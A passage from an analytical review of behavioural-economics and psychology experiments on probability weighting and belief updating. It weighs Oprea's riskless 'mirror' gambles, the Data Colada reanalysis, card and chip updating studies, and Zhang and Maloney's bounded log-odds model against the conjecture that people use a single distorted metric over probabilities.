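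There is also a simpler explanation of the average effect. Suppose people follow expected utility but sometimes slip, and slip more often when two options are nearly equal in value. Multiplying both probabilities by 0.2 shrinks the difference in expected utility to a fifth, so choices should move towards a coin toss. In a standard logistic model of such slips, a 74% preference for the safe option would fall to about 55%. The observed figure was about 59%. This is a crude calculation, since it lumps together people with different tastes and problems with different probabilities, but it means that the average effect alone is weak evidence for any distortion of probability. (As Bernheim and colleagues mention, economists now dispute whether the classic comparisons are valid tests of expected utility at all.)

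After each choice, participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. In the group that did this without first having to describe the options, the common ratio effect was 19 points for choices rated 50 or more, but it reversed to minus 15 points for choices rated lower. This difference doesn't show that the effect is a considered preference and its absence a mistake, because the ratings don't reliably separate good decisions from bad ones. People often gave low ratings because they had chosen a gamble and didn't know if it would pay off.

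### Gambles without risk

Even if the inverse-S curve is real, it might have nothing to do with probability. In *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (2024), the economist Ryan Oprea tested this by taking the risk out of gambles while leaving everything else in place. Each gamble is a set of 100 boxes. For example, 10 boxes might contain $25 each and the other 90 nothing. If a computer opens one box at random and pays out the contents, this is a 10% chance of $25. The "deterministic mirror" has the same boxes, but the computer opens all of them, adds up the money and divides by 100, so it pays exactly $2.50. Valuing the mirror at any other amount is a mistake, because there is no risk to like or dislike.

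In the main experiment, 184 people recruited online valued 12 gambles and their 12 mirrors, using lists of sure amounts that rose in steps of $1. As in earlier studies, people priced 10% and 25% chances of $25 above their expected value and 75% and 90% chances below it, and the pattern flipped for losses. They made nearly the same errors with the mirrors, on average 97% as large as the corresponding deviations in the gambles, and the median person valued the gamble and its mirror equally in every task. Oprea describes this as probability weighting in a setting without probabilities.

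People who deviated more in mirrors also tended to deviate more in gambles (the correlation between their average deviations was 0.62, counting deviations as positive when they fitted the usual pattern). If the pattern came from an attitude to risk, people should show it in gambles but not in mirrors, and only 14% did. The results hardly changed when Oprea used 4 boxes instead of 100 to make the arithmetic easier. University students with five times the stakes still showed the pattern in both tasks, but it was weaker, and only 82% as strong in mirrors as in gambles.

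In one robustness check, Oprea replaced the lists with another standard procedure for eliciting prices. This changed people's valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did. The result is especially hard to reconcile with a metric, because a person with a fixed internal distance between 0% and 10% should give a 10% chance the same weight in both procedures. If the procedure matters this much, a good part of the measured curve comes from how people answer.

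### Did people understand the mirrors?

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed the data in 2025 and came to a very different conclusion. Simonsohn summarises their work on the research blog Data Colada. Before the experiment, participants had answered four multiple-choice questions about a gamble and four about a mirror, and had to keep trying until they got each one right. Three quarters made at least one mistake. Among the rest, median valuations of mirrors matched their expected value, and those of gambles followed prospect theory.

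In these experiments, 21% of participants also gave answers that make no sense on any theory, valuing some prospect above a plainly better one, such as a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of $25. In earlier studies the figure was about 3%. Even among participants who made no mistakes on the questions, 12.4% did this, a higher rate than in any of the earlier studies that Data Colada compares.

Confusion could produce the inverse-S pattern in two ways. Some people probably took the mirrors for gambles. Others may have answered carelessly, and careless answers tend to land near the middle of the list. The middle is too high a price for a 10% chance and too low a price for a 90% chance, so carelessness looks just like overweighting small probabilities and underweighting large ones. Simonsohn adds that a price of $11 for a 10% chance of $25, which is too much even for prospect theory, is better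 explained this way. (The halfway metric, with utility proportional to money, gives about $5.)

The average prices in Oprea's experiment could come from either an intermediate metric or a minority of random answers. Suppose the list runs from $0 to $25, that 26% of people pick a point on it at random, and that everyone else gives the expected value. The group's average prices for 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% chances of $25 will then be within 50 cents of the prices given by an agent with the halfway metric, even though no one in the group has a distorted view of probability. The two explanations differ much more at a 1% chance, where the group would pay about $3.40 on average and the agent about $1.60, but Oprea's gambles didn't go below 10%.

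Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, objects that the critics made two changes at once, dropping three quarters of the participants and switching from means to medians. If one only drops those participants, the mirrors still show the pattern. Among participants who made no errors, the mean deviation goes in the direction of prospect theory in every task the argument relies on (p < 0.001 each). About three quarters of all deviations go in that direction, and people who deviate more in mirrors still deviate more in gambles. Oprea argues that the median happens to fall at a point where the two sets of valuations differ.

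The reply also disputes that the mistakes reveal lasting confusion. The questions were meant to teach people how the payments worked, and the error rate on the mirror questions fell by more than half between the first and the last. Only 12% of the errors were both on the last question and of a kind that suggests someone had confused a mirror with a gamble. People who made more mistakes also deviated more in the gambles, to about the same extent as in the mirrors, which mistaking a mirror for a gamble wouldn't explain.

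This is a good answer to the objection that people mistook the mirrors for gambles, but not to the objection that they answered carelessly. Careless people should deviate more in both tasks, which would also produce the correlation across people. The direction of the errors doesn't rule out carelessness either. In the tasks with 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% chances, someone who picked points on the list at random would err in the direction of prospect theory more than 80% of the time, because there is more room on that side. A figure of three quarters is therefore about what careless answers would produce. A few such answers affect the mean much more than the median, which is a reason to trust the median on whether most people who understood the task got the mirrors right.

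Part of the disagreement is about words. Oprea counts low-effort answers as a response to complexity, meaning the difficulty of working out what something is worth, while Data Colada calls them measurement error. The substantive question is whether such answers were as common in earlier experiments. If incoherent answers were about six times as common in the mirror experiments as in earlier ones, we can't safely assume that the same carelessness produced Tversky and Kahneman's curve, or Gonzalez and Wu's.

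Experiments can avoid the lists by asking people to choose between a gamble and a sure sum. Random answers then push the results towards 50:50 and can't create a preference for long shots. Wu ran such an experiment with both gambles and mirrors. Data Colada reports that people took more risk with unlikely gains than with likely ones when they faced gambles, but not when they faced mirrors. However, only about half of them took the gamble with a 10% chance, which is more than one would expect from people who avoid risk at every probability, but far fewer than an intermediate metric would suggest. Oprea cites another experiment with direct choices, by Ferdinand Vieider, in which people treated mirrors and gambles nearly identically.

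Bernheim and colleagues have since tried to find out when the two coincide. They paired each choice between a sure sum and a gamble with a riskless version, in which people chose between a sum such as $23 and a payment written as a formula, such as 0.8 × $30. Their results at first seem to support Oprea. People who made all their choices before answering any questions about the options picked the sure sum 76% of the time in the risky tasks and 64% of the time in the corresponding riskless tasks, where correct choices would have produced a figure of 50%. The common ratio effect was 17 percentage points in the risky tasks and 14 in the riskless ones, and it grew with p in both.

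But the similarity mostly disappeared when people understood what they were choosing. Bernheim and colleagues tried treatments that stressed the absence of risk, and separately looked only at tasks that people had described correctly. In both cases, the pattern remained strong in the risky tasks and became much weaker in the riskless ones. In the group that described each option before choosing, people picked the larger payment in 97% of the riskless tasks they had described correctly, compared with 65% of those they had described incorrectly. Some of the remaining errors may come from people who weren't sure of their arithmetic. When they had described a riskless task correctly and still picked the smaller payment, they chose an option that needed no calculation over a formula 68% of the time.

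### What this means for a metric over probabilities

The economist Peter Wakker accepts Oprea's finding that riskless choices can show the same patterns as risky ones, and says that researchers established this decades ago. But he rejects Oprea's conclusion. Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, points out that Kahneman and Tversky never claimed that their patterns were confined to risk. They derived the patterns from general features of perception, such as how people respond to changes in brightness or temperature, and expected the same features in riskless choices, so finding them there supports prospect theory. It would be odd to deny that people have a certain attitude to risk just because they have a similar attitude to something else. Wakker thinks that complexity helps to explain probability weighting but can't replace it.

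This argument works for prospect theory, but the single-metric hypothesis is more vulnerable because it makes a claim about the cause of the distortion. If people in a clearer experiment fully understood the mirrors and still overvalued a sure tenth of $25 and undervalued a sure nine tenths, the distortion would apply to fractions in general. Hobson's idea could still be right in a broader form, since a degree of belief is also a number between 0 and 1, and people might stretch all such numbers near the ends. But the metric would not be specific to probabilities, and we would expect the same errors when people judge, say, a share of a budget.

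If instead the pattern comes mainly from careless answers, there is no metric to find. The size of the apparent distortion would depend on the range of the list, so doubling the highest amount on the list should raise the price people put on the same 10% chance. An observer would estimate different weighting curves from different lists, and none would predict how the same people revise their beliefs. The large effect of changing the procedure suggests that at least some of the measured curve comes from careless answers.

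The third possibility is that people who understand both tasks value the mirrors correctly and the gambles incorrectly, and the direct choices in Bernheim and colleagues' experiment mostly support this. A metric that applies only to probability would fit this pattern. A person can know that 10% of $25 is $2.50 and still feel that a 10% chance is bigger than it is. But explanations that involve no misjudgement of probability would fit equally well. Someone who dreads the disappointment of missing a likely prize will also pay too little for a 90% chance and value the mirror correctly. These two kinds of people would behave alike in every experiment described here. They should differ only in how they respond to evidence, because only a distorted metric affects that response.

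## Do people update too much when a claim is very unlikely or very likely?

If people weigh evidence with the halfway metric, their reaction to weak evidence, relative to Bayes' rule, should be about five times as strong when the prior is 1% or 99% as when it is 50%. The obvious test is to keep the evidence the same and move the prior towards 0% or 100%. Psychologists and economists have more often kept the prior at 50% and varied the evidence. Their results are still relevant, and are less favourable to the conjecture than one might expect.

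### Bags of chips

In the standard experiment there are two bags of poker chips. One has 70% red chips and 30% blue, and the other has the reverse. The experimenter picks a bag at random, draws some chips from it, and asks participants how likely it is to be the mostly red bag. Participants know everything that Bayes' rule requires, so researchers can compare their answers with the correct one. For example, eight red chips and four blue ones have a likelihood ratio of about 30, which should raise their probability for the mostly red bag from 50% to 97%.

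Phillips and Edwards ran a classic experiment of this kind in 1966. People revised their estimates in the right direction but not far enough, which psychologists call conservatism. Someone who gave the twelve chips half their proper weight would estimate about 84%.

The economist David Grether (1980) introduced what is now the usual way to analyse such answers:

posterior log odds = α × prior log odds + β × ln(likelihood ratio)

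Researchers estimate α and β by regression. For a Bayesian, both equal 1. Conservatism means that β is below 1. If α is below 1, the person gives the prior too little weight, which is called base-rate neglect. The table shows how a prior of 10% changes after evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4.

| α | β | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 31% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40% |

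The person in the last row underreacts to the evidence and still ends up with a probability well above the Bayesian's. So when people give too high a probability for an improbable claim, they may have given too little weight to how improbable it was at the start, rather than overreacted to the evidence.

When the prior is 50%, its log odds are 0, so α has no effect. Experiments with a 50% prior therefore measure how people react to evidence without base-rate neglect affecting the result, but they can't show whether people neglect base rates.

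### Weak evidence and strong evidence

A 2019 survey of this research by the economist Daniel Benjamin concluded that underreaction is "by far the dominant direction of bias". Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, noticed that nobody had tested really weak evidence. Benjamin's appendix lists over 500 experimental treatments in which the two bags mirror each other, and in all of them the more common colour made up at least 60% of each bag.

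In their own experiment, a computer picked a green or a purple deck with equal probability. The two decks had mirror-image shares of diamonds and spades, such as 55% diamonds in one and 45% in the other. Participants saw the suit of one card from the chosen deck and stated the probability that it was each deck. Because the decks were equally likely to be picked, the correct probability for a deck equals its share of the suit drawn, so a diamond should raise belief in the first deck from 50% to 55%. The 500 participants faced 16 strengths of evidence, with the more common suit's share ranging from 50.5% to about 95%.

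People overreacted when the share was below 60%, and underreacted when it was above two thirds. They treated the weakest cards as roughly twice as strong as they were. If the strength of a card is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, a simple curve fits the results well:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

On this curve, people switch from overreaction to underreaction at a share of about 64%, so it isn't surprising that the earlier experiments mostly found conservatism.

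Careless answers could account for some of the underreaction, since random answers average 50%, but they wouldn't produce overreaction to weak cards. Rounding might, because when the share is 50.5%, anyone who answers in whole percentages and moves up from 50% must say at least 51%, which is twice the correct change. But rounding seems unlikely to explain why people also overreact to a share of 55%.

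The decks started at 50%, so this experiment varied the strength of the evidence and not the prior. But strong evidence moves a belief from 50% to the region where an intermediate metric differs most from log odds. The conjecture can therefore be tested here too, and its prediction is wrong.

| Correct answer | People (fitted curve) | Agent with a = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 56.5% | 55.0% |
| 60% | 60.9% | 60.1% |
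| 80% | 75.6% | 81.9% |
| 90% | 83.3% | 94.5% |
| 95% | 88.1% | 99.8% |

People give evidence less weight as it gets stronger, while an agent using any intermediate metric in the family gives it more. The agent's metric makes the distance from 90% to 99% too short compared with log odds, so strong evidence moves its estimate too far. Changing k, the constant that turns evidence into distance, doesn't fix this. If we lower k until the agent answers 88% where the correct answer is 95%, it will answer only 53% where the correct answer is 55%, so it will underreact to the weak evidence that people overreact to.

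The metric people use over probabilities could also explain these answers. In a footnote to *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick and colleagues acknowledge that misperceiving the difference between the prior and the posterior would look much like misperceiving the evidence. But people fall further short of the correct answer as evidence gets stronger, so the metric would have to stretch the ends of the scale even more than log odds do. The weighting curves from gambles stretch them less. A person who fits both sets of results would need two metrics, which contradicts Hobson's conjecture.

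A defender of the conjecture can reply that people first make a separate mistake, misjudging how strong the card is, and then apply the metric to that misjudged strength. Augenblick and colleagues believe something close to the first part. In their model, people have only a rough sense of how strong evidence is, so they lean towards the strength they are used to, which makes weak evidence seem stronger and strong evidence weaker. With this change, a given card should still move people too far at 1% compared with 50%, as the conjecture predicts. But the conjecture would lose much of its appeal, because errors in belief would no longer have a single cause.

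Some other treatments help show what people were misjudging. In one, the decks weren't mirror images. One deck had a share of 49.5% or 50.5%, and the other had a share well away from one half, such as 82%. If people treated 50.5% as clearly "more than half", switching from 49.5% to 50.5% should have changed their answers noticeably, but it made no significant difference. Augenblick and colleagues conclude that people distort the evidence rather than the probabilities. This result is good evidence against a jump at 50%, but much weaker evidence against an intermediate metric, which is smooth there.

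Participants also gave three cards less weight than a single card that should have led to the same answer. A metric can't explain this, because the distance moved would depend only on the total evidence. However, the questions with three cards always came later, so people may just have become less responsive over time. The overreaction to weak cards also shrank with a few minutes of practice, which we wouldn't expect if it came from a fixed sense of distance. The correct weight is 1, and the weight people gave weak cards fell by 0.074 with each of the 12 rounds. That weight was also about 0.5 lower among people who got all three questions right on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers than among those who got none right.

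These errors also affected how people spent money. When participants could buy up to three cards before guessing, most bought at least one at shares of 52.5% and 55%, where a card wasn't worth its price. At 73%, the best choice was to buy three, but 81% of participants bought fewer. An observer who assumed that they understood the cards might conclude that they enjoyed looking at cards when the share was near 50% and disliked it when the share was 73%.

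### The same pattern in market prices

Augenblick and colleagues also looked for the pattern in betting and financial markets, where nobody knows how strong each piece of news is. They define the uncertainty of a belief as p(1 − p) and its movement as the square of each change in p. They then rely on a theorem that a Bayesian's total movement must equal, on average, the total fall in uncertainty. For example, if a belief stands at 25% and the next piece of news is equally likely to take it to 50% or to 0%, the movement is 0.0625 either way. Uncertainty starts at 0.1875 and ends at 0.25 or 0, for an average of 0.125, so it also falls by 0.0625 on average. If someone overreacts, their movement will on average be larger than the fall in their uncertainty.

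The data cover more than 20,000 sporting events and over 4 million daily prices of options on the S&P 500, an index of American shares. Long before the outcome, when a day's news usually reveals little, prices moved more than uncertainty fell. Close to the outcome, when news is more informative, prices moved only as much as uncertainty fell, or less. This pattern fits the card experiment, though prices also depend on how traders feel about risk.

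Towards the end of a match, many prices must be close to 0 or 1, where an intermediate metric implies the greatest overreaction. Markets underreact at that stage, which is slight evidence against the conjecture. But the comparison sorts prices by the time left, not by their level, so the effect of strong news could be masking an effect of extreme priors. Sorting the same prices by level, with the time left held fixed, would be an easy way to check.

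### Following a hidden probability

People can also reach very low or very high probabilities gradually, as they see more evidence. *Individual Differences in the Perception of Probability* (Khaw, Stevens and Woodford, 2021) analysed an experiment in which 11 people watched a computer draw red and green rings from a box. They used a slider to report the probability of drawing a green ring. After each draw, there was a 0.5% chance that the computer would switch, without notice, to a box with a new proportion of green rings. Each person saw 10,000 draws.

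The group's median estimate stayed close to the true probability across the whole scale because some people's estimates were too close to 50%, others' were too far from it, and these errors cancelled out. Khaw and colleagues modelled each person's log odds as a straight-line function of a Bayesian's log odds, plus noise. A slope below 1 means a person's estimates are too close to 50%, and a slope above 1 means they are too far from it. When everybody was given the same slope, it was estimated at 0.985, very close to the undistorted value of 1. Letting the slope vary between people improved the fit greatly, while letting each person lean towards green or red by a different amount improved it only slightly.

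The slope also depends on which draws one counts. People moved the slider on only 8.8% of draws, and the common slope rises to 1.15 on those draws alone. The same 11 people can therefore appear either nearly unbiased or prone to exaggerate.

An agent with the halfway metric would tend to exaggerate, and one with a small enough k could end up too close to 50%, so the experiment doesn't rule out an intermediate metric. It shows that a group average can hide large errors in opposite directions, which is a problem for any test of the conjecture that uses averages. The experiment also doesn't directly measure how people with an extreme belief respond to the next ring. Those responses would be hard to judge, because a surprising ring may mean that the box has changed, so large jumps near the ends of the scale are sometimes correct. For example, if an observer is sure that 2% of the rings are green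 and then sees a green one, the chance that the box is new rises from 0.5% to about 11%, and the chance that the next ring will be green rises to about 9%.

### Starting near 0 or 1

Hobson's prediction in *Probability space has 2 metrics* is about evidence for very improbable claims. Such evidence is a poor test for an intermediate metric, because base-rate neglect leads to almost the same probabilities. With a prior of 1% and a likelihood ratio of 2, the agent with the halfway metric ends up at 7.3%, while Bayes' rule gives 2.0%. A person who weighs the evidence correctly but gives the prior only 70% of its proper weight (α = 0.7, β = 1) ends up at 7.4%.

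Evidence against the claim distinguishes the agent with the halfway metric from the person with base-rate neglect. If the likelihood ratio is 1/2, the Bayesian falls from 1% to 0.5% and the agent falls to 0%, but the person rises to 2.0%. Irrelevant evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1, would take the person from 1% to 3.9%, while the agent would stay at 1%.

The two explanations also differ for claims that are already likely. Starting from 90%, the agent overreacts to evidence in both directions. Someone with base-rate neglect overreacts to evidence against the claim and underreacts to evidence for it, because neglecting the prior pulls every answer towards 50%. Augenblick and colleagues mention an experiment by Kieren, Müller-Dethard and Weber (2022) that found overreaction to disconfirming evidence. If people overreact only in that direction, base-rate neglect explains it more naturally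 than an intermediate metric does.

The best-known result with a very low prior comes from medicine. In 1978, Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys asked 60 doctors and students at Harvard Medical School about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy people. They asked for the probability that someone with a positive result has the disease. If the test catches every case, the likelihood ratio is 20 and the correct answer is about 2%, but the average response was 56%.

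The individual answers don't support the conjecture, even though their average is close to the 50% that an agent with the halfway metric would give. Almost half of the participants said 95%, and 11 gave the correct 2%. People would get 95% if they ignored the prior completely, or if they assumed that a 5% rate of false alarms leaves a 95% chance of disease. Neither mistake involves a metric, which would have led people to answers around the middle. The average is near 50% mostly because it combines the answers of people who ignored how rare the disease was with those of people who didn't.

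People can also fail word problems like this one by misunderstanding the question. A better experiment would use cards or chips and start people at 1%, 5%, 95% and 99%, with the same evidence each time. It would have to establish what participants believed before they saw the evidence, because an error in the prior matters far more near 0% or 100% than near 50%. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) describes an experiment that used people's reported priors to work out how far they should update. The average reported priors were within six percentage points of the predicted ones. An error of six points is equivalent to evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 when the prior is 50%, but about 2.3 when a prior of 5% is mistaken for 11%. In the second case, the error could be larger than the effect of the evidence.

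The evidence would also have to be equally easy to understand at every prior. In *Inflation expectations and cognitive uncertainty*, Beckmann, Brunne and Heinrich (2026) gave 1,036 Americans professional forecasts of inflation and found that people revised their own expectations less when the presentation was more complex. So k isn't a fixed trait of a person, and a task that becomes harder at extreme priors could hide the effect of a metric. Difficulty may also draw people's final answers towards the middle of the scale, as Enke and Graeber (2023) argue in *Cognitive uncertainty*. For an improbable claim, this would look like overreaction.

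### Is privileging the hypothesis an error of updating?

The detective in Yudkowsky and Nesov's example makes a mistake before there is any evidence about Mortimer Snodgrass, so it can't be the over-updating that Hobson had in mind. Someone could make this mistake and then update on every later clue exactly as Bayes' rule requires.

It needn't be a mistake about probability. Police with no clues have to start with someone, and Snodgrass is as good a choice as any. They go wrong if they keep investigating him while ignoring people who are equally likely to be guilty. And a colleague who hears an experienced detective name Snodgrass may reasonably take that as evidence, because detectives usually have a reason for naming someone.

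An intermediate metric could still make the mistake more tempting. Raising a probability from one in a million to 50% takes evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about a million. In log odds, two thirds of that distance lies between one in a million and 1%, so most of the evidence is needed to get Snodgrass onto a shortlist of about a hundred people. Under the halfway metric, the same stretch is only 13% of the distance. A detective with this metric would feel that a random resident was nearly as close to being a serious suspect as someone on the shortlist, and wouldn't see why anyone should demand much evidence before discussing Snodgrass.

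But failing to think of the other residents would explain the mistake just as well, and a reminder could distinguish the two explanations. Suppose the witness reports that the killer had brown hair, and someone reminds the detective that Snodgrass is one of 250,000 residents with brown hair. The reminder should remove most of the suspicion if the detective had forgotten about the others, but Snodgrass should still look too suspicious if the detective has a distorted metric. The experiments with chips and cards can't show which explanation is right, because the experimenter always tells participants which possibilities to consider.

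## Do the same people distort probability in the same way across tasks?

Most of the experiments described so far measured gambling choices in one group of people and beliefs in another. But the single-metric hypothesis is about individuals, and two groups can have similar average curves even if people's choices are unrelated to their own beliefs. To test the hypothesis, researchers have to give the same people more than one task.

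The claim that people distort probability in "the same" way across tasks could mean three things. One formula might fit every task, with different parameter values in each. Each person might use the same curve in every task. Or each person might have a fixed limitation, such as a limited ability to tell probabilities apart, that bends the curve differently in each task. Hobson's conjecture requires each person to have a single curve, which is the version with the least support.

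### One formula for many tasks

Zhang and Maloney (2012), in *Ubiquitous Log Odds*, fitted the type of curve that Gonzalez and Wu used for gambles to 20 datasets from 12 studies of choice, frequency and confidence. Written in log odds, its formula is a straight line:

subjective log odds = γ × true log odds + (1 − γ) × log odds of p₀

Here γ is the slope of the line, and the crossover, p₀, is the only probability between 0 and 1 that people get right. A slope below 1 gives the inverse-S shape, and a slope above 1 gives an S shape, which lies below the true probability for small probabilities and above it for large ones.

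The formula fits some very different kinds of answers, including Tversky and Kahneman's decision weights, people's estimates of how often each letter occurs in written English (about 13% for e and 0.13% for z), and their judgements of the probability that a faint signal was present.

Under the conjecture, if the crossover is at 50%, each slope between 0 and 1 also corresponds to a metric. A slope of 1 gives the probability metric, and slopes near 0 give something close to the log-odds metric. The table shows how much longer a small step at 1% is than an equal step at 50% under each metric. The last column shows how much more strongly the same person should react to weak evidence at 1% than at 50%, relative to Bayes' rule, if they use this metric for beliefs too.

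| Slope in gambles | Weight of a 1% chance | Step at 1%, relative to 50% | Implied reaction to evidence at 1%, relative to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 24% | 18 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 9% | 8.4 | 3.0 |
| 0.75 | 3% | 3.0 | 8.4 |
| 1 | 1% | 1 | 25 |
| 1.5 | 0.1% | 0.1 | about 250 |

A slope of 1.5 shrinks the ends of the scale even compared with the probability metric, so it isn't intermediate. This matters because Zhang and Maloney found both shapes, sometimes in the same person. The slope and crossover changed with the experimental condition even when trials from different conditions came in random order, which rules out practice, fatigue or mood as the cause. They concluded that people don't have a fixed distortion.

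This counts against a single personal curve, but not decisively. If someone judges a proportion on a distorted internal scale and uses the same scale to find the matching point on a response bar, the distortion cancels out and the answer is correct. A metric alone therefore doesn't predict distortion in frequency estimates. A defender of the conjecture can attribute the changing slopes to something else, such as a tendency to hedge towards the middle when the display is hard to read. But if so, the formula's success with frequency estimates isn't evidence for the conjecture either.

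### Gambles and dots

The most thorough comparison of two tasks in the same people is by Zhang, Ren and Maloney (2020), in *The bounded rationality of probability distortion*. They had 75 people price gambles and judge proportions of coloured dots. Both tasks used the same 11 probabilities, from 1% to 99%.

The gambling task copied Gonzalez and Wu's design, but with prizes in Chinese money. In the other task, participants saw between 200 and 600 black and white dots and clicked on a bar to report the percentage that were black (or, for some participants, white). They did this 330 times in a session of about two hours. Fifty-one people came back for a second session on another day, and for them the two tasks alternated at random. The other 24 did one session and finished one task before starting the other.

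Most people had an inverse-S curve in both tasks, but about 10% had an S-shaped one. The distortions were small for dots. Individual differences were large in both tasks. The straight-line formula fitted well on average but less well for individuals, so Zhang and colleagues replaced it with their bounded log-odds model.

The model has three steps:

1. The mind converts the probability to log odds.
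2. It can represent only a limited range of log odds, so it treats any value beyond the range as if it were at the nearest end. It then spreads this range over an internal scale of fixed length, with the same amount of random noise at every point.
3. It pulls the result towards an anchor to compensate for its own uncertainty. The pull is strongest for probabilities near 50% and disappears at 0% and 100%. The coded value gets a weight of 1/(1 + κp(1 − p)), where κ sets the strength of the pull, and the anchor gets the rest.

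Take a made-up person whose range runs from −1.5 to 1.5 in log odds, or 18% to 82%. The internal scale runs from −2 to 2, the anchor is at 0, and κ is 1. Leaving out the noise, the model gives these results:

| True probability | Log odds | After clipping | On the internal scale | After the pull | Subjective probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.60 | −1.50 | −2.00 | −1.98 | 12% |
| 10% | −2.20 | −1.50 | −2.00 | −1.83 | 14% |
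| 30% | −0.85 | −0.85 | −1.13 | −0.93 | 28% |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

This person slightly exaggerates the difference between 30% and 50%, but hardly distinguishes 1% from 10%. A one-in-a-million chance would get a subjective probability only about 0.2 percentage points below that of a 1% chance, and even 0% would get 12%. Since people don't pay for prizes they can't win, they must handle impossibility and certainty separately, with a jump at each end of the curve. Kahneman and Tversky's first version of prospect theory had similar jumps.

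So this model is a version of the log-odds metric with the ends cut off, which a defender of the conjecture might want. But the cuts are much closer to the middle than one would expect. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the typical range is about 16% to 80% for dots and 35% to 85% for gambles. The typical gambler distinguishes between chances below 35% only through the pull towards the anchor.

### Which parts of the model matter?

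Zhang and colleagues tested each part of the model by replacing it with alternatives. The internal scale could use log odds, plain probability or the economist Drazen Prelec's transformation of probability. The range could be limited or unlimited, and the pull could vary with the probability or stay constant. Combining these options gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 models, one of which is the old straight-line formula (log odds, no limit, constant pull). The comparison penalised models for having more adjustable parameters.

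The bounded log-odds model had the best total score in both tasks. Zhang and colleagues also counted how many people each type of model fitted best, and each of the bounded log-odds model's three assumptions beat the alternatives on that count. The data for gambles also included Gonzalez and Wu's ten participants.

None of the 12 models used an intermediate scale such as the halfway metric, so the comparison favours log odds over plain probability, but we can't tell from it whether something in between would do better still. That might be hard to find out, because the log-odds and halfway metrics are fairly similar between 16% and 80%. A small step at 16% is 1.9 times as long as an equal step at 50% in log odds, and 1.4 times as long under the halfway metric. The two metrics differ most near 0% and 100%, where clipping makes the choice of scale almost irrelevant.

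There is some direct evidence for the pull. In *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty Underlies the Distortion*, Ren, Luo and Zhang (2021) recorded the magnetic fields produced by 22 people's brain activity as they watched rapid sequences of orange and blue dots. In half the sequences, the proportion p of one colour alternated between low and high. In the other half, it alternated between values near 50% and values far from it, so that p(1 − p), the model's measure of uncertainty, rose and fell. Each cycle took 0.3 seconds.

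The participants only had to track the proportion, but their brain activity also followed the cycles of p(1 − p). The signal for the proportion peaked about 300 milliseconds after a display appeared, and the signal for p(1 − p) peaked about 100 milliseconds later. The relative strength of the two signals was related to how much each person distorted the proportions.

This fits the idea that people automatically register how uncertain a proportion is and correct for it. But p(1 − p) also measures how evenly the two colours are mixed, so a brain that responded to the mixture as a visual pattern would produce much the same signal, though it is less clear why the signal would then be related to the distortion.

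### A ruler that changes length

A narrow range makes the probabilities within it easier to tell apart, but it loses the extremes. The internal scale has a fixed length and fixed noise, so a wider range squeezes the probabilities closer together. Zhang and colleagues measured this tradeoff with mutual information, which is how much one can learn about the true value from its noisy code.

The typical person's range was close to the best possible one, losing only 1.3% of the available information for dots and 2.8% for gambles. Using the full range from 1% to 99% would have lost 16.7% and 12.3%, respectively. Individuals fell about 10% short on average, which is worse than the typical values suggest. Zhang and colleagues add that this closeness to the optimum doesn't show that the brain calculates it, since a simple rule could produce the same result.

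If people fit their range to the task, an experimenter can change their curve by changing the probabilities on offer. Zhang and colleagues looked for this in 12 earlier studies of gambles. People's slopes tended to be lower in studies with a wider spread of probabilities (a correlation of −0.56). Twelve studies are not many, and they differed in other ways, but the model predicts a correlation in this direction.

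*Probability Distortions Reflect Boundary Repulsions* (2025) makes a similar point with a different explanation. In its experiments on gambles and perceptual estimates, people's answers were distorted near the ends of the scale and also varied less there. According to the paper, Zhang and Maloney's approach can't explain this combination. Adding a boundary at 50% split the weighting curve into two and shifted the same people's prices for identical gambles by about 15%. A fixed metric can't explain this change in price. Other work, such as *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function in Human Representation* (2025), also derives the curve from noisy perception, with finer coding near 0 and 1.

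The experiment with gambles and dots also counts against a more flexible conjecture, in which the metric adapts to its surroundings but people use the same one for every task at a given moment. The two tasks used the same 11 probabilities and, for most participants, alternated at random, so the surroundings were about as similar as an experimenter could make them. The typical range was still 16% to 80% in one task and 35% to 85% in the other.

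Zhang and colleagues suggest a possible explanation for this difference. People may be less precise about large sums than small ones, so it could help to reserve more of the scale for high probabilities, which make gambles more valuable. When they added this kind of noise to the model, the best range for gambles became lopsided in the same direction as people's. This might also explain why the crossover tends to be near 50% when people judge frequencies but near 37% when they gamble. If so, the lopsided curves in gambles come from how people handle money, and don't refute a symmetric metric for belief. But people who change the metric to suit the payoffs would still be using different metrics for gambling and for judging frequencies.

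### What stays the same within a person?

Even if the average curves differ, people with an unusual curve in one task might have an unusual curve in the other. Zhang and colleagues compared 12 measures of this kind, and the table shows the results for the two most stable. The length of the scale is how far the internal scale extends in either direction from its midpoint, and coding capacity is this length divided by the noise.

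| Measure | Correlation between tasks | Between sessions, gambles | Between sessions, dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding capacity | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Length of the scale | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.83 |

The crossover also correlated between the tasks, at 0.23. The experiment detected no positive correlation for any other measure of distortion, including the slope.

The correlations between sessions are important because noisy measurements make any relationship look weaker. If someone's capacity were perfectly stable and the experiment measured it without error, the two sessions would have a correlation of 1. There is a standard correction for this, which divides the correlation between tasks by the square root of the product of the two session correlations:

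0.40 / √(0.60 × 0.56) ≈ 0.69

So capacity may be quite similar across the two tasks once we allow for noise, although the correction is rough. The corrected figure would be closer to 0.55 if the estimates for the 51 people who came back pooled both sessions. The same correction raises the correlation for the length of the scale from 0.23 to only about 0.33. The experiment measured this length very consistently for dots, so noise is not the main reason for the weak correlation.

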